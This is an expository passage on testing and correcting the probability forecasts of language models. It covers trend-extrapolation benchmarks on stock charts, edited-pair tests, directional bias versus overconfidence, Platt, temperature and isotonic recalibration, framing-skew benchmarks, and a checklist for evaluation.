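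Simulated data provide a similar test for forecasts. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4o past stock returns without company names and asked it to forecast what would come next. Its forecasts extended recent gains, with the most weight on the latest week, although actual weekly returns tended to reverse. Price charts produced the same pattern. The researchers then simulated market returns with different degrees of persistence, including some in which gains tended to precede losses, and GPT-4o still extrapolated the recent past. The most effective change to the prompt, adding a summary of research on investors who make this mistake, reduced the extrapolation by only about 40%.

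Wang's benchmark of June 2026, Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval, makes the null exact. (A martingale is a series whose best forecast is its present value.) It uses real price charts without company names, dates or price levels, and replaces the real future with an artificial one. In one version, every chart counts twice, once as a rise and once as a fall. The average Brier score for a stated probability p is then

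½(1 − p)² + ½p² = ¼ + (p − ½)²

Each chart has both outcomes, so nothing in a chart can justify stating a probability other than 50%. Always stating 50% gives the best possible score, 0.25, and any other probability worsens the score by the square of its distance from 50%.

Wang summarizes the failure with a trend-bias index, which is the model's average probability of a rise for the fifth of the charts with the strongest past gains, minus its average for the fifth with the weakest. The index ranged from 0.113 to 0.322 across seven vision-language models. An index of 0.322 could mean an average of about 66% after large gains and 34% after large losses.

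The main test covers only five periods, and the weekly reversals in real share returns suggest that extending a short-term trend is often a mistake in real markets too, at least for shares. The models arguably had no information showing that the future was artificial, and extending a trend might be sensible in some real markets, but these points would excuse only a small departure from 50%.

### Why real histories can't separate reading from extrapolating

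A null test can show that a model follows trends, but it can't show whether the model also reads the finer evidence in a chart. Real histories, such as those in the April 2026 candlestick benchmark, seem the natural place to look. Wang proves that they can fail completely. The argument has five premises:

1. Each chart has a past trend, which is either strong or not. It may also contain a pattern that an analyst would treat as evidence, such as a breakout, in which the price leaves its recent range.
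2. The pattern appears exactly when the trend is strong, except on a random share ε of the charts.
3. One model reads only the pattern. It gives a high probability of a rise if the pattern is there and a low one if it isn't.
4. Another model reads only the trend, and gives the same two probabilities depending on whether the trend is strong.
5. A researcher has m charts with their real outcomes and one model's answer to each, and must decide which of the two models produced the answers.

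The models give different answers only on the exceptional charts. The chance that a sample of m charts contains any of these is at most mε. If it contains none, the two sets of answers are identical, and so is every score that anyone could calculate from them, whether accuracy, AUROC or calibration error. It follows that any method of deciding must be wrong at least

½(1 − mε)

of the time for one of the two models. With 1,000 charts and one exception in 10,000, mε is 0.1, so the error rate is at least 45%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

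The proof is sound, but how widely it applies depends on ε, the share of charts that are exceptions, which Wang doesn't estimate for real markets. If ε is 1%, a sample of 1,000 charts will contain about ten exceptions and the bound falls to zero. A researcher who could recognize those ten charts could tell the models apart. Ordinary scores would still be almost useless, because the models' expected accuracies can differ by at most ε, and one percentage point is less than the usual sampling error on 1,000 charts. The theorem also concerns two idealized models in one constructed market, so it shows that a score on real histories can be uninformative about what a model reads, not that every such score is.

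Edited pairs can distinguish the trend-follower from the pattern-reader. If a researcher changes the pattern in a chart and keeps the trend fixed, only the pattern-reader gives the two charts different probabilities. Without noise, one pair is enough. With noise, suppose the pattern-reader's probability moves in the right direction in a share ½ + δ of n pairs, while the trend-follower's does so in half. The chance of confusing the two is then at most e^(−nδ²/2), which is less than 0.1% for 351 pairs and a δ of 0.2.

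### Inserted signals and reversed trends

Wang's edited pairs apply these ideas. The program changes the underlying prices and volumes before drawing the chart, so the picture has no blurred or blank areas. For instance, to turn a breakout into a failed one, it lowers the last closing price back inside the earlier range and shrinks the last volume bar. The right answers come from the rules of technical analysis. The benchmark tests only whether models respond to the patterns as those rules prescribe, and doesn't assume that the rules are profitable.

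In another set of charts, the link between trend and outcome varies. Rising charts tend to precede rises in one part of the set and falls in another. A model that only extends trends will have a high AUROC in the first part and a low one in the second.

The table gives the trend-bias index from the null test, the AUROC for inserted signals, the pair score, and the difference in AUROC when the trend link is reversed. The pair score is the share of pairs in which the probability moved in the right direction. Pairs with unchanged probabilities count as half.

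| Model | Trend-bias index | AUROC, inserted signals | Pair score | AUROC lost when the trend link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.133 | 0.512 | 0.430 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.174 | 0.517 | 0.466 | 0.455 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.166 | 0.488 | 0.444 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.322 | 0.486 | 0.504 | 0.520 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.113 | 0.469 | 0.507 | 0.399 |
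| InternVL3-8B | 0.300 | 0.478 | 0.499 | 0.591 |
| Trained control | 0.114 | 0.963 | 0.909 | −0.465 |
| Trained control, calibrated version | 0.012 | 0.952 | 0.832 | −0.019 |

All seven models were close to chance on the inserted signals, but for different reasons. The three open models, which scored lowest, gave both charts the same probability in 86% to 96% of pairs. The four commercial models changed their probabilities more often, but in the right direction only 36% to 46% of the time. Many of the inserted signals were failed breakouts on low volume, where the price moves up but the rule predicts a fall. The models' combined pair score on those was only 0.12, so they seem to have followed the visible price movement.

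In a regression comparing the two influences, one standard deviation more of past gains raised the models' probability of a rise from 50% to between 55% and 60%. Inserted evidence for a rise moved it from 50% to between 46% and 51%.

The controls are models that Wang trained on the inserted signals. Their success shows that the charts contain enough information to recover the signals. But the original control had also learned to predict against the trend, as shown by its higher AUROC when rising charts tended to precede falls. The inserted-signal test alone would not have revealed this bias. The calibrated version largely avoided it and still recovered the signals.

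Wang also checked whether the models were reacting to colors, since charts show rises in green in some markets and in red in others. Swapping the colors changed the average probability by at most half a percentage point.

#### Are the charts too artificial?

The models might be reacting to traces of the editing process rather than to the inserted signals. Wang reports that a simple classifier distinguished charts with inserted signals from null charts with an AUROC of 0.93, so the two groups differ in more than their signals.

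Wang responds by giving more weight to the edited pairs whose backgrounds look like those of ordinary charts. Each pair gets a weight of 1 − e, where e is the classifier's estimated probability that the chart is edited. The pair scores hardly changed, ranging from 0.405 to 0.509. Wang concludes that odd-looking backgrounds don't fully explain the models' failure to recover the signals.

The pair scores support that conclusion, but the AUROC was near chance only before reweighting. After reweighting, it fell from about 0.5 to between 0.31 and 0.34 for all seven models, and none of the intervals included 0.5. The models were therefore worse than chance at ranking the signals on the more natural-looking charts.

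Wang accepts that reweighting can't remove artifacts that the classifier doesn't measure, or traces that appear in only one chart of a pair. Such traces matter more for the trained controls than for the seven models, because a control could have learned to recognize the editing. The edits may also disturb the trend they should hold fixed. A lower last closing price slightly reduces a chart's total gain, so a model that follows only the trend could move in the right direction without using the pattern. Making equally large edits that carry no signal and subtracting the models' response to them would address both problems.

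## Separating directional error from overconfidence, and what recalibration repairs

Most people who want to check a model can't build special test sets, but they have a record of its answers, its stated percentages and the outcomes. They can often use that record to tell whether the percentages are too extreme or biased in one direction, and how to correct them. The analysis has to use the probability the model gave to the event, because its confidence in the chosen answer can completely hide a directional bias.

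### A perfect bin with a lean inside it

Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 share prices and states 80% confidence every time.

| Call | Charts | Stated confidence | Calls that were right | Stated probability of a rise | Prices that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 500 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| "Down" | 500 | 80% | 70% | 20% | 30% |

Overall, 800 of the 1,000 calls are right. The reliability diagram has a single point, which lies on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. Yet rises were 10 percentage points more common than the model's stated confidence implied, for both "up" and "down" calls. Underpredicting rises makes the model underconfident when it answers "up" and overconfident when it answers "down". These errors cancel in the overall accuracy because the model makes equal numbers of each call.

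A diagram of event probabilities doesn't have this problem, because its points at (20, 30) and (80, 90) are both above the diagonal. Splitting the confidence diagram by predicted direction also works, including for questions with more than two possible answers.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue for always splitting this way, because a user who sees a confidence also sees the answer. In their example, a program diagnoses one of two diseases with 60% confidence. It is right 20% of the time when it names one disease and always right when it names the other. Its ordinary calibration error is 0, and its error after the split is 0.4.

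They found a milder version in a real image classifier with ten classes. In one bin, mean confidence was 54.5% and overall accuracy nearly matched it, but accuracy was about 20% when the classifier chose one class and 90% when it chose another. Few images fell in that bin. Across four classifiers, splitting the images by class often doubled or tripled the ECE, though some of that increase is probably noise, because dividing them among ten classes leaves few images in each group.

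### Mean bias

The simplest measure of a lean in the probabilities is the mean bias:

mean bias = mean event probability − base rate

In the example it is 50% − 60%, or −10 points. Like the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, it can be zero for a poorly calibrated model.

Comparing mean bias with the ECE of the same event probabilities shows how much of the error runs in one direction. The size of the mean bias can't exceed the ECE, and the two are equal when every bin errs the same way. Spiro's three models had mean biases of +0.118, +0.071 and +0.140 and ECEs of 0.115, 0.079 and 0.149, so nearly all of their calibration error was a lean towards Yes. (GPT-4o's ECE is slightly smaller than its mean bias, perhaps because of how the bins were computed.)

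Events that the models gave about a 50% chance happened less often than that. Spiro describes this as overconfidence, but "overprediction" is clearer because a 50% forecast doesn't express confidence in either outcome.

### A shift and a stretch

Logistic recalibration describes both kinds of error with two numbers. It uses log odds, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The model is

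logit P(event) = α + β·logit(p)

where p is the stated event probability and P(event) is how often the event happens when the model states p. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes the same formula as shifting and scaling the forecasts on the log-odds scale. A calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1.

The slope β measures how extreme the probabilities are. If β is 0.5 and α is 0, events given a 90% chance happen 75% of the time and events given a 10% chance happen 25% of the time, which is overconfidence in both directions. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities are not extreme enough. The intercept α measures the shift, which is easiest to see at a stated 50%, where the slope has no effect. If α is 0.5, events given a 50% chance happen 62% of the time.

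For the model with the perfect bin, α is 0.68 and β is 1.10, so its error is almost entirely a shift. In the earlier comparison, rises followed Model B's 95% forecasts 85% of the time and its 15% forecasts 47.5% of the time. Model B's α is 0.58 and its β is 0.39, so it underpredicts rises and its forecasts are also far too extreme.

#### How the two numbers interact

Overconfidence can produce a mean bias even when a model has no preference for one answer. Suppose the true chance of a rise is 60% on half the charts and 90% on the rest, and a model doubles the log odds, so it states 69% and 99%. Fitting α and β gives α = 0 and β = 0.5, which is pure overconfidence. But the mean stated probability of a rise is 84% and the base rate is 75%, a mean bias of +9 points. The bias arises because overconfidence pushes probabilities away from 50%, and all the true probabilities in this example are above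 50%.

The intercept therefore depends on how the analyst fits it. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) fixes the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, which shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. That intercept is −0.71 here. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) interprets the α from the joint fit similarly, but that α is 0 here and would not reveal the overprediction. Both versions are useful if the author states which one is reported.

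*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries that made both errors. The disease was present in 31% of the patients used to develop the model and 44% of those in Innsbruck, where other researchers tested it. In that test, the calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were both too high and too extreme. A model's predicted risks would normally be too low in a place with more disease, so the direction of a shift is hard to guess from base rates alone.

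The slope shouldn't be used alone either. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration. A model whose log odds are all too high by 1 has a perfect slope of 1, yet it assigns a probability of 73% to events that happen half the time. Van Calster and colleagues warn that even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee calibration, because the true relationship may be curved. They suggest at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and accept the intercept and slope alone for smaller samples.

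#### Why the fit needs held-out data

If an analyst fits α and β and then checks the corrected probabilities on the same cases, the new intercept will be 0 and the new slope 1. This happens even if the original forecasts were random numbers, so it is no evidence that the correction works.

The usual solution is to fit on some cases and score on others. Related cases have to stay on the same side of the split. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) leaves out one forecast at a time, but forecasts of the same question from other dates can remain in the fitting data. The paper warns that its results may be optimistic for this reason.

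### OptimismBench and the two framings

Mean bias and recalibration both require outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a lean without them. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked models for the probability of success in one prompt and the probability of failure in another. Their measure is

skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

which is the amount by which the two answers add up to more than 100. A model that gives a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing has a skew of +10.

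Of the 16 models, 14 had a positive skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic and the other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic. On 15 other items that stated the probability in the text, such as an admission rate of 25%, the offset was 0.00 for every model. So the models can report a probability they are given, and the inconsistency appears only when they have to estimate one.

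Skew measures inconsistency between the two framings. It can't measure error against outcomes, because the scenarios are invented and have none. A model that gave every student a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing would have a skew of zero, no matter how many failed.

The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are also doubtful, because a model gets a positive skew by giving too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, good or bad. A better measure of hopefulness is the model's probability of success averaged over the success and failure framings, (P(success) + 100 − P(failure))/2. The last column below shows this measure, calculated from averages that Cho and Koshiyama report for a smaller set of runs.

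| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Chance of success, averaged over framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku and Sonnet have opposite labels but gave almost the same estimates for the scenarios. Haiku even gave failure a higher probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's skew comes from inflating both probabilities, but they still classify the model as optimistic.

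The benchmark gives stronger evidence that training changes how models respond to framing. Skew was lower in all five Qwen chat models than in their base versions, and higher in all four Llama chat models than in theirs.

### Three ways to correct the probabilities

The three common recalibration methods differ in which errors they can remove.

**Platt scaling** converts a model's score x into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + exp(Ax + B)). According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), it was developed for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, but works with any model. If x is the log odds of the stated probability, Platt scaling is the same as logistic recalibration, with α = −B and β = −A. A program chooses A and B to minimize a proper score on cases with known outcomes. It can also move the outcomes slightly away from 0 and 1, which discourages extreme fits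 on small samples. With 8 rises, for example, each rise counts as 9/10 instead of 1.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log odds by a single number, T. For two outcomes this is Platt scaling with α fixed at 0, so a stated 50% stays at 50% and the method can't remove a shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling often left systematically biased probabilities for particular classes. To correct this, it added a bias term for each class, which for two classes gives Platt scaling.

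Isotonic regression, the method behind CORP's reliability diagrams, can remove a shift, a stretch or a curved error, but its flexibility also makes it more likely to fit noise.

For the model with the perfect bin, the best temperature is exactly 1, so temperature scaling changes nothing. Platt scaling moves its probabilities from 80% and 20% to 90% and 30%, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.15. The results for Model B, fitted and scored on the same 1,000 charts for simplicity, are more striking:

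| Correction | 95% becomes | 15% becomes | Mean bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 15% | −7 points | 0.2245 |
| Temperature scaling | 79% | 32% | −10 points | 0.189 |
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | 85% | 47.5% | 0 | 0.176 |

Temperature scaling improves the Brier score but makes the directional error worse. It pulls both of Model B's probabilities towards 50%, and since most of its forecasts were high, the average forecast falls further below the base rate.

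Platt scaling and isotonic regression often perform similarly on real forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) applied both to event forecasts made without a language model, fitting them only on earlier questions. On 4,974 questions, the Brier score was 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling.

### Recalibration as a test of discrimination

Model A gave every chart a 70% chance of a rise and has no calibration error to correct, so its Brier score stays at 0.210 under all three methods. Recalibration takes Model B's score from worse than Model A's to clearly better, at 0.176. Once the calibration error is gone, the two scores differ because of resolution.

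The improvement also helps users. In the earlier example of a contract that pays 100 if the price rises, Model B's user did worse than Model A's when the contract cost 40. With the corrected probabilities, Model B's user buys the same contracts as Model A's user at that cost and does better at a cost of 50 or 75.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on current models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* A model read up to 16 experimental results and gave the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true. The researchers fitted Platt scaling separately for each of three areas of biology, using half of the cases, and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves.

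| Forecaster | Brier score as stated | After Platt scaling | AUROC as stated | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Classifier trained on this task | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both commercial models' stated probabilities scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, but much better after correction. The models could already distinguish true hypotheses from false ones before correction, and their AUROC hardly changed because each correction preserved the order of the cases it applied to. The trained classifier still performed best after every model had received the same correction, so its advantage reflects better discrimination and not only better calibration.

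The untrained models tested by Igoe and colleagues underestimated how often hypotheses were true. Their points lie above the diagonal on a plot whose horizontal axis is the probability the model assigned to the hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues call these models "systematically underconfident", but a model that gives a 20% chance to hypotheses that are true 45% of the time is too sure that they are false. This error is directional, and temperature scaling couldn't fully correct it.

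### Where recalibration fails

Recalibration adds no information about individual cases. It can change an answer from "down" to "up", for example by raising a forecast from 40% to 56%, but it then raises every other 40% forecast to 56% too.

Recalibration also needs outcomes from cases like those the model will face. Igoe and colleagues point out that a new kind of experiment has no record of such outcomes. For many questions about the future, the outcomes are known only after months.

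#### A new base rate

A correction can become useless if the base rate changes. Suppose someone corrects Model B in the month when 70% of prices rise and keeps using the correction when only 45% rise. If the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, prices rise on 67% of the charts where the corrected forecast is 85%, and on 24% of those where it is 47.5%. The Brier score is 0.247, no better than without the correction.

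If the analyst knows the new base rate, there is a simple repair. As long as charts that precede a rise look the same as before, and likewise for falls, the intercept should change by

logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

or −1.05 here. The forecasts become 67% and 24%, and the Brier score falls to 0.202.

The EM algorithm can estimate the new base rate from cases whose outcomes are unknown. It starts from a guess, adjusts every probability to fit that guess, takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) cites evidence that this works better after a calibration that includes a bias term than after plain temperature scaling. In markets, though, the charts before a fall may well look different in a new month, and then the adjustment would be wrong.

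#### A new model or a new kind of question

A correction that worked for one model may harm another. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting system that averages and reconciles several runs of a language model. They found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so they multiplied the log odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 60% into 67%. They call this Platt scaling, but it has no intercept, so it can't remove a directional bias. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the multiplier instead on the same benchmark, with each question left out in turn, gave 0.1071. Fitting it on a different benchmark gave 0.1104, about half the improvement.

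A year later, researchers from the same laboratory tried the √3 correction on forecasts by GPT-5.1, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542 (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*). Both the model and the questions had changed, so the result doesn't show which was responsible, but it is a good reason to recheck a correction after every update.

One correction may not fit all the questions in a single test. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fitted 216 separate recalibrations to prediction-market prices. The average intercept was close to zero for politics but had a magnitude of 0.41 for cryptocurrency, enough to move a 50% forecast to 60% or 40%. The largest intercepts came from thinly traded markets. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives each source of questions its own intercept, with a penalty on large values. All sources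 share one slope, so this method can correct different directional errors but not different degrees of overconfidence.

### Corrections without outcomes

A model's preference for one answer or wording can sometimes be removed without knowing any outcomes. The simplest method is to ask about both the event and its opposite, then average the two resulting estimates of the event's probability, much as one averages over both orders when answer options are swapped.

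Yuan and colleagues tested a broader version on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: the opposite event, sets of events of which exactly one must happen, and chains in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and a program changed the forecasts as little as possible to remove every contradiction. The Brier score improved by 2.8%.

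That gain is modest for the effort, since each cluster had about seven questions and averaging ten forecasts of the original question improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts removed all the contradictions but made the score 4.0% worse. The best method used a smaller model that read the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved the score by 9.3%, but training the smaller model required known outcomes.

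Consistency-based methods would also leave a directional bias unchanged if the model's answers don't contradict each other, as with the model that gave every student a 90% chance of passing.

Instructions are even easier to apply, but the evidence for them is weak. When Igoe and colleagues told models to start from a prior of 50%, calibration improved modestly and discrimination got worse. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic, its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they interpret as removing about a third of its skew of +10. However, 49.5 is very close to the model's chance of success averaged over both framings, so the warning may have made its estimates more pessimistic without making them more consistent.

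### An order for checking a model

The order of the checks matters, because there is little point in recalibrating a model that can't tell cases apart.

1. **Define the event.** Fix what counts as a Yes, including ties such as an unchanged price, and convert every answer to a probability of that event. Record the replies that can't be converted.
2. **Compare with the best constant rule.** Use the more common answer for accuracy and the base rate for the Brier score. Falling short of either is a warning but doesn't prove a lack of skill, as Model B and the biology forecasts show.
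3. **Measure discrimination.** Use the AUROC of the event probabilities, or the Peirce score if there are only Yes and No answers, with an interval that allows for related cases. If the result can't be distinguished from chance, recalibration can at best turn the model into a constant forecast.
4. **Measure the lean.** Compare the share of Yes answers and the mean event probability with the base rate, and split the reliability diagram by predicted direction. If possible, ask some questions in both framings, to separate a preference for a word from a belief about the event.
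5. **Recalibrate and retest.** Fit the intercept and slope on one set of cases, then score the corrected probabilities on newer ones that played no part in the fit. Compare them with the uncorrected probabilities and with a constant forecast set to the old base rate, and repeat the check whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.
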